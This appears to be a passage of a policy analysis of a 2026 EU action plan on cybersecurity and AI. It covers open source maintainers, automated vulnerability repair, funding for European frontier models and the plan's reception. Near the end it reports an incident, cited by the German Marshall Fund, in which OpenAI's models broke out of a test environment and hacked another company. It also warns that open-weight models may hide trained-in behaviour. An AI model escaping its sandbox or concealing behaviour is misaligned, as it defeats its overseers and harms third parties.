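The Commission words the first figure as "98% of the total codebase contains open source". This almost certainly means that 98% of codebases (a codebase is the complete code of a program or product) contain at least some open source code, not that nearly all code is open source. Plaintext Group's *Securing Open Source Software at the Source*, an older American report, also gives 98% as a share of codebases. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed group, puts the average share of open source code in a modern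 piece of software at 77% to 90%.

The second figure is wrong on the Commission's own evidence. It writes that codebases in critical infrastructure average "about 80%" with a high-risk or critical vulnerability, but its footnote gives these figures by sector:

| Sector | Codebases with a high-risk or critical vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Energy | 89% |
| Healthcare | 88% |
| Manufacturing | 88% |
| Aerospace, aviation, automotive, transport and logistics | 87% |
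| Internet and software infrastructure | 80% |

The simple average is 86.4% and the lowest figure in the table is 80%, so the Commission has understated the problem by Black Duck's measure.

Even the correct average is a weak argument for the campaign. A codebase counts as vulnerable if it contains one vulnerable component, even if the product never runs the faulty part. Tools like Black Duck's work mainly by comparing components with lists of known vulnerabilities, many of which already have a patch. In those cases the maintainer has fixed the flaw but the product's maker has not adopted the new version, so more help for maintainers would not solve the problem. Anthropic's backlog is better evidence that maintainers need help.

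### What AI-generated reports do to maintainers

Maintainers have complained about the growing number of AI-assisted security reports since at least the spring of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, permanently ended the project's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real flaws, because too many of the reports were low-quality AI text. Anyone could produce a plausible report in minutes and hope for a payment, but Stenberg's team had to read the code to check whether it was true.

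Other maintainers have had better experiences. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, writes that AI has changed its security work "in both directions" and that new tools find real vulnerabilities faster. It has taken part in Project Glasswing since the first day, so at least one European organisation had early access to Mythos Preview while ENISA had none. In May, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) believed it was the only participant based in the EU.

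The Eclipse Foundation also has a security team, which it is now enlarging, to judge how serious reports are, talk to the people who send them and advise projects on fixes. A volunteer who receives as many reports has nobody to pass them to. Better models reduce the number of false reports but increase the number of real ones, which take much longer to deal with.

AI companies have begun to pay for some of this work. Briefly's *Linux Foundation Receives $12.5 Million for Open Source Security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services as donors. The money is partly meant to help fit security tools into maintainers' existing routines, so that the tools do not create extra work.

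### What an automated repair has to do

Suppose an open source library reads image files, and someone reports that a file with a false length in its header makes the library write beyond the memory reserved for it. An attacker could use such a file to take over a computer that opens it.

The repair system first has to reproduce the flaw. It builds the affected version of the library in an isolated environment and tries to create a file that makes it crash. The system can later use that file to test a patch. If it can't trigger the crash, the report may be false, or the flaw may need conditions the system has not recreated.

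Next it proposes a patch. The easiest ways to stop the crash are to reject that particular file, which leaves the flaw in place for a slightly different file to trigger, or to remove the feature that reads it, which breaks the library for people who need that feature. A proper repair compares the stated length with the available memory wherever the library relies on that length, which may be far from the line that crashed.

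The system then checks that the flaw is gone by running the original file again, followed by thousands of altered versions, a technique called fuzzing. It also runs the project's own tests and compares how the software handles ordinary images before and after the patch, to check that nothing else has broken. Neither check is complete. If a project has few tests, a patch that damages an untested function may pass, and a patch can also create a new vulnerability. Help Net Security reported in 2026 that the patch for Dirty Frag, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, introduced another flaw, Fragnesia.

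Finally, a maintainer has to accept the patch. They will be responsible for the code from then on, so they need to understand the change. They may want it shorter, written in the project's usual style, or adapted for older versions that people still use. The tool can help by supplying the file that triggers the crash, the test results and a clear explanation, but the maintainer still needs time to decide.

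Some projects have no maintainer left to decide whether to accept a patch. The problem is common enough that an engineer from the software company SAP gave a conference talk in Prague on how to detect abandoned projects (OpenSSF, 2026). Someone still has to publish a good patch for an abandoned library, and every product maker that uses the library has to learn about it.

### How well automated repair works

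The largest public test so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open source programs written in C and Java. Each system had to find flaws, prove each one with an input that triggered it, and write patches, which the organisers tested.

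According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them (80%). They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 (61%). The average cost was about $152 per task. The totals combine all seven systems, so they overstate what a team with one system could expect. The lower rate for real flaws may mean they are harder to repair, but 18 is too few to be sure.

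Academic tests from the same year found lower success rates. In *SEC-bench*, Hwiwon Lee and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents documented flaws from real C and C++ programs. The best agent patched 34% of them, and the highest success rate for producing an input that triggered the flaw was 18%. Much of the gap is probably because DARPA's finalists had spent two years building systems for this job, while Lee and colleagues tested general coding agents. Both sets of results predate the models of 2026 and probably understate what the same methods can do now.

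Convincing a maintainer to accept a patch is harder than passing an organiser's tests. Google DeepMind provided some evidence on this in October 2025, when it said that its repair agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open source projects, some with millions of lines of code. Maintainers saw only patches that Google's researchers had reviewed and approved. Google did not say how many patches the researchers had rejected, so neither the success rate nor the human effort behind each fix can be calculated.

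Automated repair therefore looks good at writing and testing patches, at a price even a small sponsor could afford. Much less is known about how many of these patches maintainers would accept without a specialist in between, or how many cause problems later. Europe's own programmes should measure both, because maintainers' time is the scarce resource.

European teams would not have to build everything themselves. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes how OSS-CRS, a system from the American competition, moved to OpenSSF so that projects could use it in practice. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, which also came from the competition and has since searched for flaws in other open source projects. Both are open source, so an EU sponsor could run them without an American company's permission, though both need an AI model.

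### The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign

Under Key Action 6, ENISA would first map the open source components that matter most to critical infrastructure. The Commission had already planned this mapping in its Open Source Strategy of June 2026, and in the action plan it only asks ENISA to speed it up. ENISA would then draw up a preliminary list and match projects on it with sponsors.

Governments, EU bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, manufacturers and other organisations could volunteer as sponsors. They would work closely with the maintainers and could contribute skilled people, AI models or tools. ENISA would also build a catalogue of AI-powered services that maintainers could use to repair vulnerabilities faster. Separately, governments and other eligible users could have firms from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve scan the open source components in their critical infrastructure.

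CERT-EU, which the Commission names as a possible sponsor, already has a tool that confirms flaws and writes patches using publicly available models. A pilot could therefore start with CERT-EU and a few willing projects, without waiting for the Blueprint or access to a restricted model.

The campaign's effect on maintainers' workload depends on what sponsors contribute. A hypothetical project might receive ten reports a week, two of them about real flaws. Its maintainer would need an hour to check each report and four hours to repair each real flaw.

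| What the sponsor contributes | Maintainer's hours per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| A scanner that doubles both the reports and the real flaws | 36 |
| A tool that writes tested patches, each needing an hour's review | 12 |
| An engineer who checks all reports and passes on only real flaws with tested patches | 2 |

Providing a scanner is the cheapest way for a sponsor to help, but it makes matters worse, at least until the project has worked through its old flaws. Providing an engineer helps most but is also the most expensive option, so a sponsor that wants good publicity at low cost will prefer to send software. ENISA could prevent this by requiring sponsors to check each flaw before reporting it and to offer a patch. The Commission says the campaign should reinforce projects' existing ways of working, but it does not set this requirement.

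A maintainer also has to decide whether to trust the helper. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small compression program found in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years making useful contributions to win the trust of the program's overworked volunteer maintainer. Free help from a stranger now looks more suspicious. ENISA could make sponsors easier to trust by confirming who they are. The plan does not mention such checks, but they may be one of the campaign's more valuable services.

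The incentive to sponsor is less clear, because if one power company pays to secure a shared component, its competitors get the same patch for free. Manufacturers have a stronger motive, because from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will make them responsible for vulnerabilities in their products, including those in open source components. It will also require them to share any fix they develop for such a component with its maintainer. Manufacturers will naturally concentrate on the components they use, so a public sponsor may have to take on widely used projects that no company regards as its own.

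Open source groups had asked for more dependable support. In October 2025, OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Open Source Supports Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* called for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund to invest in the technologies Europe relies on. The Open Source Initiative supported the proposal and also wanted the EU to give ENISA money for security audits, simulated attacks and bug bounties (*Keeping Europe safe and advancing Open Source*). The campaign guarantees maintainers no money. Its results are to inform an Open Source Maintenance Instrument under the June strategy, so lasting support depends on what the Commission does with that instrument.

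The Commission wants to expand the pilot if it proves successful but does not define success. It could count accepted patches, record how long each took from report to release, and ask maintainers whether they spent less time on security. These measures would be better than counting the flaws found, since maintainers already have too many. By early December ENISA did not appear to have published its list of components, its criteria or the catalogue of services.

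### The Grand Challenge on repair

The idea for Key Action 7 came from researchers. In the spring of 2026, a group of professors at Dutch universities began collecting signatures for a letter supporting a European competition, which they called AIxCC, the abbreviation DARPA had used for its own. According to Security Delta's *AIxCC Launches Call for Support for the EU AI & Cybersecurity Grand Challenge* (2026), hundreds of university researchers and the Dutch government's Cyber Security Council supported the letter. The Commission cites the letter in the action plan.

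The professors wanted teams from universities and industry to study what attacks AI could carry out, now and in the future, and build systems to defend against them. Above all, they wanted Europe to gain expertise. The Commission chose the narrower aim of an AI system that helps security teams through the whole repair process. This is sensible given the backlog, but it leaves out the study of attacks, and people who have never built an attack may find it harder to judge whether a patch stops one.

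The Commission has also described the contest in different ways. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the press release of 7 July, calls it a competition to develop "AI solutions for cybersecurity", a phrase that could cover almost any work in the field. The plan itself describes companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and open source communities working together on a "common mission" to develop one system. A competition and a joint project need different rules. In a competition, organisers can compare rival teams on the same set of flaws, as in DARPA's final, but the teams have reason to keep their methods to themselves until the end. Partners in a joint project share methods from the start, but nobody learns which of several approaches works best.

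The Commission could combine the two by letting teams compete on repair and requiring the winners to publish their systems. It plans to test promising solutions in realistic conditions and make them available across Europe. This would go further than DARPA's final, which ended once patches had been tested. A European contest could, for example, give points only for patches that maintainers accept, or test whether a hospital can install them without interrupting its work. But maintainers would have to agree to take part, and the organisers would have to pay them for their time, or the contest would increase their workload instead of reducing it.

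The plan sets no budget for the Grand Challenge or the other key actions, and the Grand Challenge also has no prize or closing date. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a separate contest to build a European AI model. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which manages EU cybersecurity funding and is to support the Grand Challenge, opened a call worth up to €96 million on 1 September. The Grand Challenge is not among the seven topics listed in ECCC (2026). One topic, worth €15 million, covers AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities and reducing threats, so a team working on repair might get funding from it. The Commission also expects three Horizon Europe research projects, whose subjects include automated repair, to start at the end of 2026.

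Germany is further along with its own competition. Handschuh (2026) reports in *KI-Cybersecurity-Competition* that the federal research ministry is offering up to €2.5 million for work on AI defences against cyberattacks, with applications due by 18 January 2027. This is much less than the $8.5 million that DARPA awarded to the top three teams in its final. If the EU contest opened at the end of December and took as long as DARPA's, it would finish at the end of 2028.

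## European models, computing power, money and skills

The European Commission argues in the action plan that Europe needs its own frontier models. It expects them to cost "hundreds of billions" of euros, only part of which public budgets can cover. In December 2026 Europe had far less than that. One large open model was in development, and seven governments had just launched a research laboratory due to start work in 2027. An organisation worried about losing access to models before Europe has its own would benefit more from Key Action 8, which would let European defenders run existing models on European computers.

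### Why the Commission wants European models

The European Commission regards frontier AI as a strategic asset with both military and civilian uses, and does not think Europe can rely on it while foreigners control access. It wants models under European control for sensitive work, including defence. Europe also relies heavily on foreign companies for the data centres where models run, and a European model on an American company's servers would still depend on that company. According to Commission figures cited by The Record, European companies' share of Europe's cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, while three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%.

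The Commission also argues that the cost of going without European models will grow every year as the gap in AI capability widens, but the plan's introduction says the gap is narrowing because open source models keep improving. Both can be true, because several of the strongest open models are Chinese and can catch up with American ones while European models fall further behind. But a European defender willing to use a Chinese model would then lose less by waiting for a European one than the Commission suggests. The Commission does not estimate the cost of going without European models, saying only that it "may be even larger" than the cost of building them.

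### How much of the money is new

The plan mentions two sums, neither of which is new money for frontier models. The first is €200 million for research on AI in cybersecurity. Existing programmes are already spending this money, and it runs until the current EU budget ends in 2027. The second is €100 million for young companies in strategic defence technology, only part of which will go to cybersecurity and AI firms. It comes from the European Innovation Council's investment fund, which already buys stakes in technology companies and is expanding into defence.

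Two larger funds are outside the key actions. On 4 August, the European Commission announced that the Scaleup Europe Fund legally existed, with a target of €5 billion (*Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments*, 2026). The Commission had promised in the plan that the fund would make its first investment in 2026, and the fund did so in the autumn. According to Stanciuc's *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026), it invested in ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company.

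The plan also describes a possible European facility for buying large stakes in technology companies, on which the Commission had been consulting since June. On 25 November the Commission proposed a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which appears to be the same facility under a new name. The fund's legal basis is in the Quantum Act, which the Commission proposed the same day, but the fund could invest in any technology the EU considers critical.

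The table compares these sums with the capital spending of the American company Meta, which in July was expected to total about $125 billion in 2026. At that month's exchange rate, this is about €110 billion, or €300 million a day.

| Money | Amount | State in early December 2026 | Time Meta takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on AI and cybersecurity | €200 million | Existing programmes | 16 hours |
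| Stakes in defence technology companies | €100 million | Existing fund with a wider purpose | 8 hours |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | €5 billion (target) | New fund, first investments made | 17 days |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Proposal | 5½ months |

The comparison is rough, since Meta's capital spending pays for equipment and buildings across its whole business, but it helps explain why the Commission wants another fund. The European Innovation Council invests at most €30 million in a company and the Scaleup Europe Fund at most €300 million, according to HedgeCo's *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The larger amount equals one day of Meta's capital spending.

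The proposed fund could make much bigger investments, but its size depends on the seven-year EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still negotiating. Over seven years, €50 billion comes to about €7 billion a year, which AI companies would have to share with quantum computing and other technologies. Virkkunen calls €50 billion a "starting point", and the Commission estimates that its wider push for technological sovereignty needs about €500 billion. If all of the fund's €50 billion were public, every euro would have to attract nine more from elsewhere to reach that total. That looks optimistic, because the region attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, as Stanciuc notes.

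### EUROPA, the model in development

In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to support one project to train a large European model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). On 19 June it announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The US export block began a week before this announcement, so it can't have prompted the competition, which had opened months earlier. EUROPA's model is to be open source and work in all 24 official EU languages.

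Competitors had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that EUROPA's model will have about 500 billion and should come out in 2027. It would be about 125 times as large as the 4-billion-parameter model that Domyn released in October. The EUROPA consortium, which includes two of Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes, can use up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for a year.

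A model's size is a poor guide to its ability, which also depends on the training data and the amount of computing used in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations per parameter for each token of text. Domyn trained its small model on 13 trillion tokens. If EUROPA trained its model on the same amount of text and used all 500 billion parameters for every token, training would take about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. However, many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and if EUROPA's does the same, it could fall below the threshold.

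A 2027 release would come nine to 20 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the best models could by then handle cyber tasks roughly four to 19 times as long as Mythos Preview could. Even if EUROPA's model matched Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, it would therefore be behind the frontier, though still very useful for searching old European software for flaws.

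Releasing EUROPA's model as open source creates a cybersecurity problem that the Commission does not discuss in the plan. Nobody could withdraw the model from European defenders, but attackers could use it too. The better the model is at writing exploits, the harder an open release will be to justify. A model safe enough to release openly might therefore be too weak to replace Mythos 5.

葉 reports that Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, says Europe needs more investment and has to persuade its own companies to use European systems. The Commission could increase demand by having public bodies use the model, though a hospital would do better to choose whichever model finds the most flaws.

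### The new laboratory

The Commission also promised in the plan to keep working with France and Germany on a "European Frontier AI Initiative", which would make research bets, attract talent and help researchers start companies. Both countries had called for European AI sovereignty at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris on 17 June, during the export block (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026).

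On 2 December the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). This is probably the same project with more members, since the name and purpose are so similar. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founding countries, together with the Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

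The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The difference may be the value of the public computing time.

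EFAI's €800 million over five years comes to €160 million a year, which is too little to compete with the leading American companies by training ever larger models. It could pay for several hundred good researchers and some original work, as long as the public computers are available when the researchers need them. That seems a sensible use of the money, because a country that wants to train a frontier model five years from now will need people who already know how to do it.

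Two other initiatives are aimed more at industry. In September, 19 EU countries launched a joint AI project worth more than €10 billion. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes it as an attempt to build Europe's own AI ecosystem. In early December, eight companies, including Airbus, BMW and the French AI developer Mistral, promised to speed up AI development in Europe. *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (Euronews, 2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, which is a forecast of economic benefits rather than funding.

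### Computers and the law to build more of them

The EU already has AI Factories, which are centres built around its public supercomputers where companies and researchers can get computing time, data and technical help. Gigafactories would be much larger and meant for training the most advanced models. The EU opened a call for seven of them on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Sites of this size take years to build, so defenders cannot plan on using one soon.

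The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June, is meant to increase computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. It would treat frontier AI projects as priorities and give them a share of the EU's computing resources, in addition to what governments provide. The proposal's definition of frontier AI includes models that "approach" the state of the art, so EUROPA could qualify even if its model came out a year behind the leaders.

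The Act would also create data centre acceleration zones, where builders would get permits and grid connections more quickly. It would set common criteria for how "sovereign" a cloud service is. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecommunications companies, welcomes the proposal but fears that a few large companies will get most of the benefit from the zones. It wants the faster procedures to apply everywhere.

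American technology companies object to the sovereignty criteria. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) makes the case against them on behalf of CCIA, an industry association whose members include several of these companies. The objection is self-interested, but any rule that excluded the cheapest or most capable supplier would leave buyers with higher prices or less capable services. The criteria are easier to justify for some uses, such as a military network, than for others, such as a town's parking permits.

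In December 2026 the Act was still a proposal. The European Parliament had presented a report on it in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), but still had to agree on a text with the Council. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds support for the proposal among EU stakeholders and says that most of those who consider it discriminatory are from outside the EU.

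### Running available models on European computers

Under Key Action 8, the Commission and the Member States "will aim" to let defenders use AI Factories to test, train and run available models for cybersecurity. This could protect defenders from suddenly losing access to a model, but only if they can download its weights.

Suppose a grid operator wants to search its control software for flaws with an open-weight model of 500 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which is too much for six 80-gigabyte AI chips, and the model needs further memory for the code it analyses. Few hospitals or water companies own a machine with that many AI chips. An AI Factory could load the weights once and let many organisations use them.

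If the developer or its government later regretted releasing the model, the copy in the AI Factory would keep working. The operator's code and the list of unpatched flaws would also stay on European computers. The operator could train the model further on data about its own equipment and past incidents, which might partly make up for the gap in general ability.

None of this works for Mythos 5 or OpenAI's leading models, because their developers keep the weights. A European computer could only pass requests to the provider. An American company could in theory install a copy in a European data centre. But sending the weights abroad would much more clearly be an export, so the US government would have a stronger legal basis for blocking it than it had in June. If the company kept control of the copy, the government could also order the company to switch it off.

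A downloaded model does not improve, and its developer may decide not to release the next version. No provider watches for misuse or repairs weaknesses in the safeguards, so the AI Factory running the model would have to do that work.

The Commission does not mention reserving any of this capacity for emergencies. Users of public supercomputers usually have to apply for time and then queue. This is acceptable for a planned search of old code but useless to a national response team in the middle of an attack. A little capacity reserved for such teams, with a model already loaded and tested, would help them more than a large allocation they had to apply for.

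### How far behind the available models are

The best available measure of the lag on cyber tasks is still AISI's July estimate that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Even Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, performed significantly worse than the newest leading models.

The German Marshall Fund thinks the best Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but says they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. The comparison with Fable 5 makes the Chinese models sound more capable than they are, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. If a user removes a Chinese model's safeguards, the model may write an exploit that Fable 5 refuses to write, even if it is much worse at writing exploits than Fable 5 would be without safeguards.

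AISI's range of four to seven months applies to Mistral only if its models are as good at cyber tasks as the leading open-weight ones. If they aren't, a defender who insisted on a European model would be further behind the newest models. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long as the newest ones can, and a model a year behind only about 17%.

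Some organisations will accept that drawback because they don't want to use a Chinese model. Running a Chinese model on European computers keeps the user's data out of China, but it does not rule out flaws or hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. A defender could reduce the risk by letting the model read code and suggest patches, having a person check each patch, and giving the model no access to live systems. These precautions are reasonable for searching old software but harder to maintain during an attack, when there is little time for checks.

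### Training the people who would use the models

Key Action 9 is a set of training modules to teach cybersecurity professionals to use AI. The Commission is working on them with governments and industry through the Cybersecurity Skills Academy, which relies largely on training that companies, universities and other providers pledge to offer.

The Commission expects AI to worsen the shortage of cybersecurity staff, because teams will need people who understand both fields. The training modules will be more useful if they teach skills that outlast any one product, such as recognising a false alarm or testing a patch before installing it. Companies that pledge free training have an incentive to teach their own tools instead. Key Action 8 also requires people who can install and maintain a large open-weight model. That skill is rarer, and a short course won't produce many people who have it.

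### Independence or managed dependence

French President Emmanuel Macron is the most prominent supporter of European independence in AI. He backs the €50 billion figure for the equity fund and said in Paris in early December that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He also said that Europe could win the race.

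The German Marshall Fund disagrees, calling full technological sovereignty "neither achievable nor a practical policy goal". It expects Europe to move sensitive national security data to European systems and keep American technology for commercial and industrial use. France's domestic intelligence agency, for example, announced in June that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with software from the French firm ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier.

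The Commission's position is somewhere between the two. It writes that the EU "must" develop sovereign frontier models, but devotes much of the plan to getting access to foreign ones.

The argument for independence is strongest if a cut-off might last for years. A substitute model can mostly cover an 18-day block. A lasting break with the United States would leave Europe relying on ageing models, or on new Chinese releases that could also stop. Only a European developer could then supply better models, and it would need to have set up its frontier laboratory before the break.

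But Europe's spending will not make it independent of the United States. A fund that might invest €7 billion a year from 2028, across several technologies, will not match companies that each spend many times as much on computing. Even a successful European laboratory would need advanced chips, most of which American companies design. Europe's part in chip production gives it some leverage, which is a reason to negotiate with the United States rather than try to do without it.

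Managed dependence looks like the better policy for cyber defence over the next few years, provided that Europe keeps a good open-weight model installed and ready. This fallback would cost very little compared with a frontier model, and it would put defenders roughly level with criminals, most of whom will be using the same open-weight models. Defenders would still be at a disadvantage against a foreign intelligence service with its own frontier model, so the case for spending far more is stronger for defence ministries than for hospitals.

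## How the plan was received

Most speakers supported the action plan when the European Parliament debated it on 7 July 2026. Journalists and policy analysts were more critical. Some thought it repackaged existing tools, and others took it as proof that Europe depends on the United States. The formal response was limited. National officials heard presentations in July, and Sweden's government set out a preliminary position at the end of August.

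### The debate in Parliament

The debate followed Virkkunen's presentation in Strasbourg. According to the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the session also dealt with heatwaves, wildfires and the car industry.

Members from across the political spectrum largely supported the plan, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Most wanted more European control over digital technology, including public procurement rules that create demand for European products. They disagreed about whether this requires deregulation or better enforcement of existing rules. European Outdoor Group's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes the split slightly differently, reporting that some members blamed excessive regulation for Europe's dependence and others blamed a lack of investment.

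Salvatore De Meo, an Italian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), called the plan "a strategic choice" for Europe's security and competitiveness, endorsing its general direction rather than any particular measure. Eunews' *AI and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that he also cited an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV and insisted that AI must never replace human judgement.

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the same group, was more sceptical about Europe's position. "Our dependency is not primarily about AI models," she said, according to Bertuzzi. She thought the bigger problem was the infrastructure that models run on. She also said Europe had strong AI research but too few companies at the frontier. Bart Groothuis, the Dutch liberal, commented more on the threat than on the plan, warning companies that hackers using the latest models would "operate at the speed of light" and try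 to put them out of business.

De Meo, Salla and Groothuis all belong to either the EPP or Renew Europe, so their remarks don't confirm that the left and the Greens also supported the plan. That claim is based on Roccia's summary.

Virkkunen told members that seven of the nine key actions would begin in the autumn, the European Outdoor Group reports. This matches the plan, which schedules seven actions for the second half of 2026. The other two are the evaluation capacity, due in 2027, and access to the AI Factories, which the Group lists only "as of 2026".

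### Which coverage is independent

Much of the July coverage repeats the Commission's account. HBKIK's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the website of a Hungarian chamber of commerce, opens with the press release almost word for word. Europalov's *EUs handlingsplan for nettsikkerhet og kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law, does the same but labels the text as the Commission's.

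*The EU adopts an Action Plan on AI risks and cyber threats* (Cuomo, 2026) is a proper news article, but it relies on Virkkunen's statements and quotes no critic or outside expert. Judging the plan's reception by the number of articles would therefore overestimate its support. The article also says that the Commission wants models to be accessible to European "citizens", whereas the plan deals with access for organisations such as hospitals and national authorities.

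Bertuzzi, The Record, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and the German Marshall Fund offer their own analysis. Bertuzzi attributes the harshest judgment to unnamed "critics", who say the plan is a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork instead of solving complicated problems.

### Old tools in a new package

Bertuzzi calls the plan "a patchwork of existing regulatory tools and new initiatives". The description is fair, since four of the nine measures extend work that the Commission or ENISA was already doing, though reusing existing tools is a problem only if they are unsuitable.

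Funding is a better reason to criticize the plan. Several bodies get more work but no more staff, so they will have to neglect something else or do the new work badly. ENISA is the obvious example, because the Commission itself argued in January that the agency lacked the resources for its existing work.

Virkkunen answered the charge of repackaging by saying that the EU was "not starting from scratch". She argued that it already had robust legal and policy foundations and was now turning them into action.

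Sweden's government likes the plan's reliance on existing structures, which others criticise. In a memo of 31 August, *Meddelande om handlingsplan för cybersäkerhet och artificiell intelligens* (Försvarsdepartementet, 2026), the Swedish defence ministry says that EU measures should build on existing structures as far as possible, and worries that new ones would take resources from the countries' own operational work. The argument is strong because a new European body would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the national teams it was meant to help.

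Sweden wants common structures for testing advanced models soon, but it wants any cost to the EU budget covered by moving funds within the current seven-year budget, which ends in 2027. If other governments take the same position, the Commission can pay for the plan's new measures before 2028 only by cutting other spending.

### Whether existing law is enough

In May, members of the Parliament called EU rules inadequate for models like Mythos. Virkkunen told them in July that the AI Act gave Europe "the world's strongest framework" against the risks of advanced AI. She wanted governments and companies to apply the cybersecurity laws in full, and she singled out NIS2 as urgent.

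The best argument for her position is that nobody had yet seen these laws at work. As of 7 July, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models for almost another month, and product makers did not have to report exploited vulnerabilities until September. Lawmakers trying to fill gaps in the rules would have had to guess where they were.

The EU designed the reporting rules in the Cyber Resilience Act before AI changed the speed and scale at which people find security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that companies will struggle to investigate and report so many flaws on time, and that ENISA will struggle to process the reports. It therefore thinks the planned update of ENISA's reporting platform could be one of the most important parts of the plan.

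This somewhat overstates the danger, because the Act requires reports only on vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. But the Center could still be right if AI increases the number of those too.

The Commission's position is weaker on access to models, because none of these laws requires providers to supply them. The Record also points out that the United Kingdom has no law comparable to the AI Act, yet governments that want to test frontier models now look to its AI Security Institute. This suggests that a country can gain considerable influence through expertise alone.

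The plan proposes no new legislation, but it would work better if the Parliament and the Council passed two laws the Commission had already proposed. These are the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would strengthen ENISA, and the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify reporting. According to the European Outdoor Group, Virkkunen used the debate to ask the Parliament to move quickly on both.

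### Too dependent, or too European

Bertuzzi thinks Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. The Record considers the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure and notes that no frontier AI laboratory has its headquarters in the EU. If both are right, the most important of the nine measures depends on foreign companies choosing to follow it.

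The Commission barely disputes this, writing in the plan that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether frontier capabilities are available in Europe. Virkkunen responded that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security and should raise private capital to build its own.

Salla's objection is harder to answer, because it also applies to a European model that runs on American computers. By her argument, computing power and companies should come before access to any particular model. The AI Factories and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act partly address this, but the Commission devotes its first pillar to testing and obtaining models.

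techUK, a British technology industry association, worried that the plan's "strong sovereignty framing" could sideline companies from outside the EU. Its *EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless finds the chapter on international cooperation encouraging, partly because it mentions the evaluation network that Britain's institute coordinates. The association planned to take a delegation of members to Brussels in September to ask officials about the EU's cybersecurity plans.

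The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that the EU and partners such as the United States will set up different procedures for access and evaluation. AI companies would then have to go through several procedures, and defenders would wait longer for the models. This is plausible for evaluation, where the AI Act creates binding duties, but less of a danger for access, because a provider that finds the Blueprint burdensome can ignore it. Virkkunen had said that the Blueprint would serve as a basis for "cooperation and alignment with international partners".

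The German Marshall Fund is more hopeful. It sees the plan and the June US executive order as parallel efforts that could support a lasting transatlantic dialogue on frontier AI. It also cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company as evidence that AI needs stricter safeguards.

The German Marshall Fund also reports that at the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for a US-led international coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, including rules on structured access to advanced models. They made this proposal before the plan came out, so they were not responding to the Blueprint. But it suggests that the companies whose cooperation the Blueprint needs would prefer to settle the rules on access in a US-led forum.

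### Whether the plan is too slow

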